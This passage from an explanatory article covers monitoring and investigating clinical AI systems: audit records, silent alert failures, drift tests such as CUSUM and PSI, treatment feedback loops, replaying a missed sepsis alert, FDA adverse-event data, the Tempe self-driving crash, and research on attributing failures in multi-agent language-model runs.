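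| Scans reached the algorithm | No | No | Yes |
| Algorithm produced an output | No | No | Not for many large or thin-slice scans |

The first "no" in each column is where to start looking. In the sepsis example, the equivalent counts would be laboratory results received, scores calculated with a real lactate value, scores above the threshold, alerts sent and alerts opened. If the feed stopped, the first two would fall to zero while the total number of scores stayed at 48,000 a day.

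The record should also give the reason whenever a component doesn't run or a rule doesn't fire. "No suitable scan", "image too large" and "out of memory" call for different responses, and a blank entry could mean any of them. The lead-screening failure would have been much easier to diagnose if the software had logged the result of each condition. Anyone who opened the record for a two-year-old would have seen that the child's smoking status had kept the reminder from firing.

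The log in which staff were supposed to document rule changes had no entry for the lead rule since 2006. The software also logged changes automatically, but a fault in the automatic log made it impossible to work out their order or dates. Wright and colleagues eventually had to restore old backup tapes and compare the versions of the rule on them.

In Oregon, nine of the 21 suspicious patterns remained unexplained. When staff edited an alert, the new version overwrote the old one, so the researchers often couldn't tell what the alert had looked like when its behavior changed. Kassakian and colleagues recommend using the EHR's option to keep earlier versions.

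A dated record of changes can show which change to investigate, even when it doesn't fully explain the problem. In October 2010, the number of reminders about heart-disease drugs in Oregon at least doubled on the day someone edited the rule that generated them. The edit added to the list of drugs that suppress the reminders, so it should have reduced their number, and nobody could explain the increase.

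The change record has to cover the lists that an alert or model depends on, as well as the alert or model itself. The amiodarone alert broke because of a change in the drug dictionary, the nerve-pathway algorithm because of a scan description, and the height reminder because of a department used for scheduling and billing. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more malfunctions that involved the codes for how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or as eye drops. The people who maintain these lists may not know which alerts depend on them.

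Sometimes the relevant change is outside any computer system. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, began firing much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. Interviews pointed to several factors, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time. The hospital's dashboards showed the rise but not its cause, so a change record should also include major changes in clinical practice.

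### Whether uptime monitoring would do

Every hospital already has software that checks whether its servers are running. This uptime monitoring is cheap and catches crashes within minutes. All this may therefore seem excessive, and that is partly right, because detecting a failure usually takes much less information than explaining it. A weekly email of run counts was enough to reveal both of the Mayo Clinic's silent algorithms, without a full audit record.

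But uptime monitoring would have missed most of the failures described here, because the software was running. The amiodarone alert ran without errors but looked for the wrong code. The nerve-pathway algorithm was ready to process scans that never arrived. In one of the 68 cases that Wright and colleagues collected, a hospital sent its imaging orders to an outside service that judged whether each scan was appropriate. A connection fault stopped the replies for four days, and nobody complained. The hospital found out because it had an automatic monitor that counted alerts instead of checking whether a server responded, and the count had fallen from more than 1,000 a day to zero.

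A better uptime check sends a test patient through the whole chain every day and confirms that the expected alert appears at the other end. For an alert that fires only a few times a year, this may be the only quick way to detect a failure. Some hospitals don't allow tests in their live systems, though, and a test in a separate copy can miss a fault that exists only in the live one.

The test patient also has to be up to date. If Brigham and Women's had created one in 2008 with amiodarone recorded under code 40, the alert would have passed its test every day while failing for every patient who started the drug after the code changed. The hospital would have discovered the problem only by placing a new order for the drug, as a doctor would.

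## Detecting drift from logged decisions

A daily check on a test patient can keep passing while drift makes the model less accurate for real patients. A hospital with full audit records can look for drift in the inputs, scores and alerts it already holds, but some drift shows up only once someone adds the patients' outcomes.

### Three kinds of change

Let *x* be the model's inputs for a patient and *y* the outcome, here whether the patient develops sepsis. P(x) describes how common each set of inputs is, and P(y) describes how common sepsis is. P(y|x) is the chance of sepsis for a patient with inputs *x*.

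Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients at the invented hospital have high readings, such as a fever and a fast heart rate. Sepsis develops in 20 of these patients (10%) and in 8 of the other 800 (1%), for a total of 28 cases.

| What changes | Patients with high readings | Sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 28 |
| P(x): the hospital opens a ward for frail patients | 400 | 46 |
| P(y): an outbreak doubles the number of cases, whose readings look the same as before | 215 | 56 |
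| P(y\|x): doctors start antibiotics later, so high readings carry twice the risk | 200 | 48 |

A log without outcomes clearly shows the new ward, because high readings double. It doesn't show the later antibiotics, because the inputs and scores stay the same. It barely shows the outbreak. Sepsis cases double, but high readings rise only from 200 to 215, because most patients with high readings don't have sepsis.

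P(y) can't change alone, since it follows from the other two. Researchers still treat a change in P(y) as a separate type of drift because a hospital can estimate the new sepsis rate from the log if patients with sepsis look the same as before. The hospital knows from past data that 71.4% of patients with sepsis and 18.5% of the others have high readings. If 21.5% of all patients now have high readings, it would estimate that about 5.6% have sepsis. The estimate would be wrong if the extra high readings came from a few frail patients.

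Drift often has ordinary causes. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* notes, for example, that new laboratory instruments can change the inputs and updated treatment guidelines can change how inputs relate to outcomes.

### Comparing two periods

The simplest methods compare recent data with a reference period. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the hospital takes one score per patient from each period, because repeated scores for one patient aren't independent. For every possible score *s*, it calculates the share of patients at or below *s* in each period. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

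D = max |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|

If 90% of patients scored 0.40 or less last year and 82% do now, and the gap is smaller at every other score, *D* is 0.08. With 1,000 patients in each period, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.08 deserves attention. With 100 patients in each, the cutoff is about 0.19, and the test would miss the same change. With a million in each, the cutoff is about 0.002, and the test would flag changes too small to matter.

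The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, divides the scores into bands. If *e* is a band's share of patients in the reference period and *a* its share now, the index is

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose the low, middle and high bands held 70%, 20% and 10% of patients last year and hold 60%, 25% and 15% now. The three terms of the population stability index are 0.015, 0.011 and 0.020, which add up to about 0.05. By the usual rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 is a minor change. Yet the share of patients in the high band has risen by half, which the nurses would notice.

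The reference period should come from live use. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, was generally several percentage points lower on live data than on past records. A hospital that took its reference from the research database might therefore get a drift alarm on the first day.

### Adding up small changes

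*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) distinguishes abrupt drops in performance from gradual declines, which can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. A standard control chart is good at catching abrupt drops. Suppose a model normally flags 10% of the 400 patients it assesses each week. Chance gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so the usual upper limit, three standard deviations above the normal rate, is 14.5%.

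A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches smaller changes because it carries evidence over from week to week:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 11)

Here *x_t* is the percentage flagged in week *t*. The formula subtracts 11, which is halfway between the normal 10% and the 12% the hospital wants to detect, so the sum falls back toward zero in ordinary weeks. The alarm sounds when the sum passes 5.

| Week | Flagged | Calculation | Sum |
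|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 + 10 − 11 = −1, so 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 0 + 12 − 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 13% | 1 + 13 − 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 12% | 3 + 12 − 11 | 4 |
| 5 | 13% | 4 + 13 − 11 | 6 |

The alarm sounds in week five, although no single week came near 14.5%. If the true rate rose to 12% and stayed there, the cumulative sum would take about six weeks on average to signal, and the single-week limit about four months. But the cumulative sum gives more false alarms, roughly one every six to nine years by standard approximations, compared with fewer than one every ten years for the single-week limit. A second sum, which adds 9 − *x_t* each week, would catch a decline such as the slow fading of the amiodarone alert.

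The hospital has to restart the sums whenever it changes the policy. When version 7 raised the sepsis threshold, the share of patients flagged would have fallen that day even without drift. Charting the scores themselves avoids this problem.

A change in the mix of patients can also set off the alarm. The risk-adjusted version accounts for this by first estimating each patient's chance *p* of a positive output from characteristics such as age and sex. If the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds, each positive output adds ln 2 − ln(1 + *p*) to the sum and each negative one subtracts ln(1 + *p*). A positive output adds 0.60 for a patient with a 10% chance but only 0.22 for one with a 60% chance, for whom it is less surprising.

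Once outcomes are known, the hospital can track accuracy directly by counting how many sepsis cases the model caught and how many alerts were correct. It should also check calibration, which is whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk develop sepsis. If better care halves every patient's risk, the model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change, but its probabilities are now double what they should be. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which calibration deteriorated while the ranking stayed fairly stable, so a hospital monitoring only AUROC would have missed the deterioration.

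### What researchers have found in real data

Hospitals saw a sharp example of drift in the early months of COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals canceled elective surgery.

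The alert rate rose partly because there were fewer patients. Even if alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the rate would have risen to 14%. The drop in patients doesn't explain the increase to 1,363 alerts, which may have come from, for example, sicker patients or the model flagging COVID-19 as sepsis. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so their data can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

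In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. Their model's average AUROC across 14 conditions barely changed during the first wave. However, a test that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the change in the data, with some delay.

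The test needed a lot of data. When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never gave a significant result. With 4,000 images, the test detected a 40% increase. A small hospital might take months to collect that many images. Sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in patients aged 65 or over.

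In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in the hospital within two weeks, and their detector compared the model's outputs over time without using patient outcomes. The detector found changes at one hospital in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease then fell by 0.12. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. It also found no shift over the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it found one in April 2020.

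They also simulated retraining the model whenever the detector signaled, and report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. That figure is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnosis groups they describe. The evidence that the detector can find changes in practice is more convincing than the estimated gain from retraining.

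A detected change may also be harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers a chest X-ray model computes, in six ways that mathematically couldn't affect its outputs. A monitor of those internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the outputs never did. When the researchers changed the images themselves, with alterations such as blur, noise and rotation, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. The original models fell short of the team's own quality standard, but two better ones gave the same contrast.

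Changes in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score, which measures errors in the probabilities, would worsen. But a measure of the model's internal numbers best predicted losses in AUROC, so watching only the outputs isn't enough. An alarm from either monitor is a reason to check some cases, but it doesn't show that the model needs retraining.

The most relevant new monitoring study of 2026 was still a simulation. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray products on 1,462 past images at two British NHS trusts. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. At one trust, risk-adjusted cumulative sums stayed within their limits for most findings and signaled a change for four. At the other, the team could not do this analysis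 because the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before they had extracted it.

There is still little evidence from live use. El Arab and colleagues' review, which covers studies up to February 2026, includes few examples besides the Mayo Clinic's work. In one, a team monitored a blood-culture model in real time while hiding its outputs from clinicians, and the model's performance stayed stable although the clinical context changed. The review found no prospective trial that tested whether monitoring improves patients' outcomes, so although hospitals have good reasons to monitor their models, they don't yet have good evidence on which method helps patients most.

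### Outcomes that arrive late or only for some patients

A missed case of hip dysplasia may take 20 years to come to light. Even deaths in the hospital can be reported late, so Subasri and colleagues retrained on the previous 60 days of data to allow for the delay.

Missing outcomes can be worse than late ones because they can make a model look perfect. Tuttle and colleagues found that at their chosen threshold, Epic's newer sepsis model caught 62% of the patients who developed sepsis. Suppose a hospital tested for sepsis only when the model raised an alert. Of every 100 cases, it would record the 62 that the model flagged and miss the other 38, so its records would show that the model had caught every case.

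Reviewers can look for errors by checking a random sample of the model's decisions, including patients it considered healthy. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* for systems that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, which UK rules don't yet allow. Radiologists would still read a random selection of those images, because a hospital loses its usual way of finding errors when they stop reading them all.

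Checking the X-rays takes radiologists' time. Suppose a problem has been missed in 1% of the X-rays labelled "normal", and the hospital wants to notice if that rises to 2%. It would need to check about 800 images to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which would take 27 hours at two minutes per image. Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. The hospital could spread the checks over several months, but it would then detect the rise later.

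To reduce clinicians' workload, a second AI system can grade the first, with clinicians checking only some of its grades. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes randomly auditing such an AI judge and using a cumulative sum to track how often clinicians disagree with it. If an AI system that drafts visit notes starts to omit follow-up instructions, the judge's scores might hold steady while clinicians find more faults. But disagreement can also rise because the judge has changed or the cases have become harder, so clinicians still have to investigate the cause.

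### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom, without treatment, would develop septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those cases. The hospital then records 20 cases of shock among the 100 alerts. The model was right about the risk, but its alerts now seem half as accurate as in the silent trial.

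If the hospital retrains the model on these data, the model will estimate such patients' risk at 20% instead of 40%. It may then stop flagging them. If it does, doctors will stop treating them early, and the rate of shock will return to 40%. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call a model in this position a victim of its own success.

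They also describe the opposite loop, using a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. Doctors offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose chance is at least 10%. The transplant patients don't get it and die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for the next ones. Monitoring would show that the model's predictions kept coming true.

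The effect of alerts may well be large enough to distort monitoring in practice. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. Some of that difference may have other causes, such as general improvements in care.

One solution is to judge the model only on patients who received standard care, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes. Suppose the staff were too busy to act on 30 of the 100 alerts. If chance decided which 30, about 12 of those patients would develop shock, which gives the correct 40%. If the staff skipped those 30 because they looked well, perhaps only three would develop shock, and the model would look worse than it did before the correction. The method works if, among patients with the same recorded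 characteristics, the decision to treat was unrelated to their remaining risk, but doctors often act on information they don't record.

Statisticians can also give untreated patients extra weight. If doctors leave one in five patients of a certain type untreated, each untreated patient of that type counts as five. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses such adjustments for a model that predicts hospital readmission. The adjustments become unreliable when nearly everyone gets treated. If doctors treat 98% of flagged patients, each untreated one counts as 50, and a single unusual case can change the result.

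A randomized trial avoids these assumptions. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest assigning whole units or hospitals at random to use the model or not, but they note that such trials are costly, can take years and may be unethical. In the example above, randomly withholding even five of every 100 alerts would cause about one extra case of septic shock. That would be hard to justify once a hospital has good reason to believe its alerts help.

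For routine monitoring, a hospital can use its existing audit records of who saw each alert and what treatment followed. If accuracy seems to fall while staff act on more of the alerts, treatment may be preventing the outcomes the model predicted. The hospital should rule this out before it retrains the model.

### Too many charts

A hospital that monitors 20 inputs in each of 10 patient groups runs 200 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm every week, the hospital should expect ten a week, and staff would soon ignore them.

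Luis and colleagues faced this problem on a smaller scale. They ran a separate chart for every finding, product and direction of change, and allowed each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole study. They acknowledge that some of their signals may be due to chance. With 80 charts, for example, chance alone would produce about four false alarms.

The hospital can't simply drop the subgroups, because an average can hide serious harm to a few patients. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes unequally across groups. Pooling data from several hospitals can hide changes too. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with breast-cancer images in which monitoring each site separately detected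 drift better than monitoring all sites together. The improvement was 1.4% to 10.3% on a measure that penalizes both missed drift and false alarms.

The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each then has a 0.025% chance of a false alarm, but the hospital would need about three times as many patients to detect the same change, and small groups may never have that many. Another approach is to act only when the same chart signals two weeks in a row. If the weeks are independent, this reduces false alarms from ten a week to one every two weeks, but it delays action by a week. A cumulative sum has to be reset after the first signal, since otherwise it would still be high the next week.

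Setting the alarm limit is partly a clinical choice. *KAISEN* (2026) tests a cumulative sum of the gap in a model's errors between patients with public or no insurance and those with commercial insurance. It compares three limits but recommends none, because the right one depends on how much harm a delay would do and how much work a false alarm would cause. A sensible hospital would choose in advance a few charts that track changes that could seriously harm patients, and investigate every alarm from them. It could treat alarms from other charts as hints to follow up when staff have time.

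Some groups are never charted because the data needed to identify them is missing. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that hospitals often don't measure the characteristics that matter. An eye-screening model may do worse at clinics with poor cameras, for example, but nobody can chart that if the log doesn't identify the camera. Saving the device type with each image takes almost no extra effort.

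### Whether overrides can stand in for outcomes

If clinicians override more of a model's outputs, the model may be getting worse. Overrides are a convenient signal because they arrive within minutes and the hospital already records them.

With sepsis alerts, however, most overrides are correct even when nothing has changed. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about 86% of the time. If the model got worse and the share of correct alerts halved, a nurse with perfect judgment would go from dismissing 86% of alerts to dismissing 93%, but the override rate of the nurse who dismissed every alert would stay at 100%.

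Deference to the AI has the opposite effect. Luis and colleagues asked four clinicians at each trust to accept or reject the AI's findings over ten sessions. Agreement stayed flat at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to their statistical model. The clinicians at the second trust were trainee radiologists who did the reviews alongside their normal duties, while those at the first were experienced radiographers with time set aside. The trainees may have stopped thinking for themselves, or they may have learned when the AI was reliable, but the researchers couldn't tell which without knowing the correct answers.

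The override rate can stay level while the model gets worse if staff also defer to it more, and it can rise because staff are more tired even when the model has not got worse. Averages across staff can also hide changes in individual readers. At the second trust, one reader's agreement drifted up and another's drifted down, although neither crossed the control limits.

Overrides also provide no information about patients who never set off an alert, such as the one who scored 0.57 at 03:12. To find missed sepsis cases, somebody has to read the charts of patients the model didn't flag. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 1.5% of those patients developed sepsis, so a reviewer would read about 67 charts to find each missed case, which would take 11 hours at ten minutes a chart. The hospital can save time by sampling more charts from patients who scored just below the threshold, as long as it records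 the sampling rates and uses them to weight the results.

The override rate is therefore a poor substitute for outcomes, but a sudden change in it is a good reason to review cases. A clinician could review 50 random alerts a month, half overridden and half accepted, without seeing the score or what the first clinician did. At ten minutes each, this would take about eight hours. The reviews would show how often the overrides were right, and whether that was changing.

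## Finding the cause of an adverse event

An adverse event is harm to a patient connected with care, whether or not a device or a person was at fault. In the invented sepsis case, the patient deteriorated at about 08:15, five hours after a score of 0.57 had produced no alert. With full audit records, investigators can establish the timeline, replay the decision, first as it happened and then with one part changed at a time, look for the same pattern in other patients, and then ask why the hospital's safeguards failed.

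### Fixing the timeline

The timeline has to continue past 03:12. The model ran again at 03:27 and every 15 minutes after that. The lactate result was filed at 03:40, so the 03:42 run should have used it, and an alert half an hour late would have been a much smaller failure than no alert all night.

Suppose every record from 03:42 until the deterioration lists lactate as pending because the feed from the laboratory to the model had stalled at 03:30. The laboratory took 90 minutes to file the result, which kept it out of the 03:12 and 03:27 scores, and the stalled feed kept it out of every later one. Investigators who opened only the 03:12 record would find the laboratory's delay but miss the stalled feed.

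Logs rarely contain everything investigators need. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that automatic logs of an AI system's steps may lack the clinical context of an error, which makes the error hard to reproduce. The sepsis log can't show whether the ward was short of a nurse that night, or whether a doctor saw the lactate result in the chart at 04:00 and decided to wait. Investigators have to ask the staff, and should do so within days, while people still remember.

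### Replaying the decision with one part changed

Investigators first rerun the 03:12 decision with the same input snapshot, model version and policy version 7. They get 0.57 and no alert, as on the night. If the results didn't match, anything they learned by changing parts would apply to a different system. They then change one part and keep the rest the same.

| Replay | Score | Threshold | Result |
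|---|---|---|---|
| As on the night | 0.57 | 0.60 | No alert |
| Lactate available on time | 0.68 | 0.60 | Alert |
| Old threshold | 0.57 | 0.55 | Alert |
| Previous model | 0.54 | 0.60 | No alert |
| Previous model and old threshold | 0.54 | 0.55 | No alert |

To find out whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors may stop the drug and see if the symptoms go away, or give it again and see if they return. Balendran and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI, in which investigators reproduce the error and then remove or vary components to find the one responsible. Replaying software is easier than repeating a treatment because it doesn't put a patient at risk.

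The results rule out the vendor's latest update as the cause of the missing alert, because the previous model scored this patient lower and would have sent no alert under either threshold. The remaining possible causes are the late lactate and the higher threshold.

Changing one part at a time can also miss parts that contributed. Suppose the policy's mute rule had also been active. A timely lactate result raises the score to 0.68, but the rule mutes the alert. Switching off only the mute rule leaves the score at 0.57, below the threshold. An alert appears only when both are changed. Four parts with two settings each have only 16 combinations, and a simple risk model takes seconds to run, so investigators should try them all.

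### Two causes and no verdict

The late lactate result and the higher threshold both pass the usual test of a cause, because the alert would have gone out if either had been absent. The replays can't show how to divide responsibility between them, since that depends on what people should have done. If the laboratory promises lactate results within 60 minutes, it broke its promise. If the committee raised the threshold after a careful study of false alarms, it made a reasonable decision with a known drawback. If it ignored a warning that the change would miss patients, its decision was much worse, but the replay results would be the same.

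The list of causes also depends on which changes investigators test. With a threshold of 0.57, the system would have sent the alert. It might also have done so with a model that treated a pending lactate test as a warning sign, since doctors tend to order the test when they are worried, but few people would blame the hospital for not using a model that did not exist. A hospital that wanted to blame the laboratory could run the lactate replay and omit the one with the old threshold. Its report should therefore list every replay, including those that made no difference.

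Nash and colleagues write that the UK has no established framework for accountability when AI makes an error, and that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the clinician responsible for all resulting decisions. Applying that rule to the sepsis case would put the blame on a nurse who never received an alert.

Nor do the replays establish that an alert would have helped. For that, someone had to open the alert, start treatment, and start it early enough to work. Suppose staff open 80% of night-time alerts and promptly treat half of the patients concerned, and prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 30% of those it reaches. The chance that the alert would have prevented the harm is then

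0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12

or 12%. The hospital can take the first two figures from its own records of similar alerts and the third from clinical studies. The average could still be far off for this patient. If a doctor had already given antibiotics at 03:00, the alert would have added almost nothing.

In many legal systems, a patient has to show that better care would probably have prevented the harm, and a 12% chance is well short of that. The hospital's safety team still has a strong reason to act, since 100 such missed alerts would mean about 12 patients harmed unnecessarily.

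### The same pattern in other patients

To decide which part to fix, the hospital has to run the same replays on all its other patients, because one case isn't enough to go on. Suppose that in the three months after version 7 took effect, 200 patients had a highest score between 0.55 and 0.60, and ten of them developed sepsis. With the old threshold, the system would have caught those ten and sent 190 false alarms, or 19 for each patient caught.

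The investigators then rerun every record as if the laboratory had filed its results within 30 minutes. Suppose this raises the scores of 15 more patients above 0.60, and six of them developed sepsis. The hospital would catch fewer patients this way, but with only 1.5 false alarms for each one caught. It would probably do better to speed up the laboratory first and then reconsider the threshold.

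This comparison needs the records of patients who came to no harm, because late lactates may have been just as common among them.

### Why the safeguards failed

A hospital has other safeguards besides any single alert. Laboratories phone the ward about dangerous results, doctors look up the tests they ordered, and engineers watch the data feeds. So investigators also have to ask why none of these safeguards caught the problem.

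Suppose the laboratory did phone at 03:45, but the ward had moved a month earlier and the call rang in an empty office. The feed's monitor sent its warning to an engineer who was on leave. The committee had planned to review version 7 after a week but canceled the meeting. The hospital can fix each of these failures, but no replay would have found them, because they happened outside the chain that produces the score.

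Restoring the old threshold would still leave the hospital with a feed that can stall all night unnoticed, and the next patient might score 0.52, below even that threshold. An investigation that stopped at "Version 7 raised the threshold" would therefore miss part of the cause, although the finding is true and points to an easy repair.

### What device databases show without logs

Most published research on harm from medical AI was done without records like these. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which puts the reports in a database called MAUDE. An early analysis, by David Lyell and colleagues in 2023, covered 266 reports on machine-learning devices. *From model failure to system harm* states that 16% of these reports described actual harm, 9% described consequences for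 the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses. It also warns that such reports can't provide reliable estimates of how often harm happens.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 823 AI devices to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. They are not necessarily the most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

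The reports often lack basic facts:

| Missing information | Share of the 943 reports |
|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% |
| When the event happened | 32% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% |

The second figure comes from the researchers' counts, 610 of 943, although their text gives 73%. The missing dates are the most serious problem, because without a date an investigator can't work out which version of the software was running.

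Reporters classified 91% of the events as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Both death reports indicate no link to the device. One maker wrote that it couldn't investigate because the user had refused to troubleshoot. Babic and colleagues argue that typical AI problems, such as poor performance on a new population, don't fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE data with safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 903 AI devices studied, only 77 had a report or notice in either source. For 18 of those 77, at least one problem was coded as "insufficient information". Half of these 18 devices were recalled, either before or afterwards, compared with about 4% of the other 885. A vague report may therefore be a warning sign, although the estimate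 is very uncertain. Many problems also go unreported, since 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no report or notice in either source.

The hypothetical sepsis case might never appear in MAUDE. At 03:12 the software worked as version 7 specified, so the hospital might see no malfunction to report. If it did file a report, it could well write only that no alert appeared and the patient deteriorated.

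### The Tempe crash

Investigators can learn much more from a detailed log, as the investigation of a self-driving car crash shows. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had the data from the vehicle's driving system.

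The car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, though someone who knew only that the car hadn't braked in time might have assumed that its sensors missed her in the dark. The system then repeatedly changed its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed its response for one second, as it was designed to do to avoid braking for false alarms.

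A log of final actions would have contained none of this. The sepsis hospital should likewise keep the whole series of scores and the inputs that changed between them.

The NTSB also asked why the safeguards had failed. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The company relied on a human operator to step in, and she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

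### When an agent takes many steps

The sepsis model makes one calculation at a time, but an AI agent uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, searching records, calling software tools and acting on the results. Suppose several agents together arrange a patient's discharge in 60 steps, and the patient goes home without a blood test she needed. Any of the 60 steps could contain the mistake, and changing one could change everything that follows.

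Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error by an imagined correction. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *τ* be the run that failed and *τ_t* the same run with the action at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The decisive step is

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ_t) = 0 }

One definition of the cause of a failed run is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. To build the Who&When benchmark, three experts spent 84 hours identifying this step in 184 failed runs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

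Language models did poorly on it. The best method for finding the responsible agent gave the model the whole log at once and was right in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the exact step gave the model the log one step at a time and was right in 14.2% of cases.

Results have since improved. In October 2026, Liao, Zhai and colleagues, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reported results that work out to about 69% for the agent and 45% for the step. Their method maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then uses the map to trace the wrong answer back to as many as four steps that may have caused it. A language model then judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. They used GPT-4o, as in the main 2025 tests, so the improvement didn't require a newer model. A hospital that relied on this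 method would still look at the wrong step more than half the time.

### Testing a diagnosis by running it

A method may also score well on such a benchmark without being good at finding causes. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. In their collection of 596 failures, most agents had given up, and replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66. On failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than chance. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a set of runs into which researchers had inserted errors. No reasoning appeared after the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

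A better test is to correct the suspected mistake and see whether the run then succeeds. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had agents handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. When a run failed, another model chose one action to replace. The software restored the shop to the moment before that action, replaced it, and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, it also replayed the original action five times from the same point, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, 28% of the continuations succeeded.

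The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. In one failed run, the agent hadn't sent a customer the required email about compensation. Seven models supplied a better email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. Two corrections, nine steps apart, could each make the same run succeed, much like the lactate and the threshold. Canale and Soulis say that their score measures whether a correction works, which isn't always the same as finding the earliest cause.

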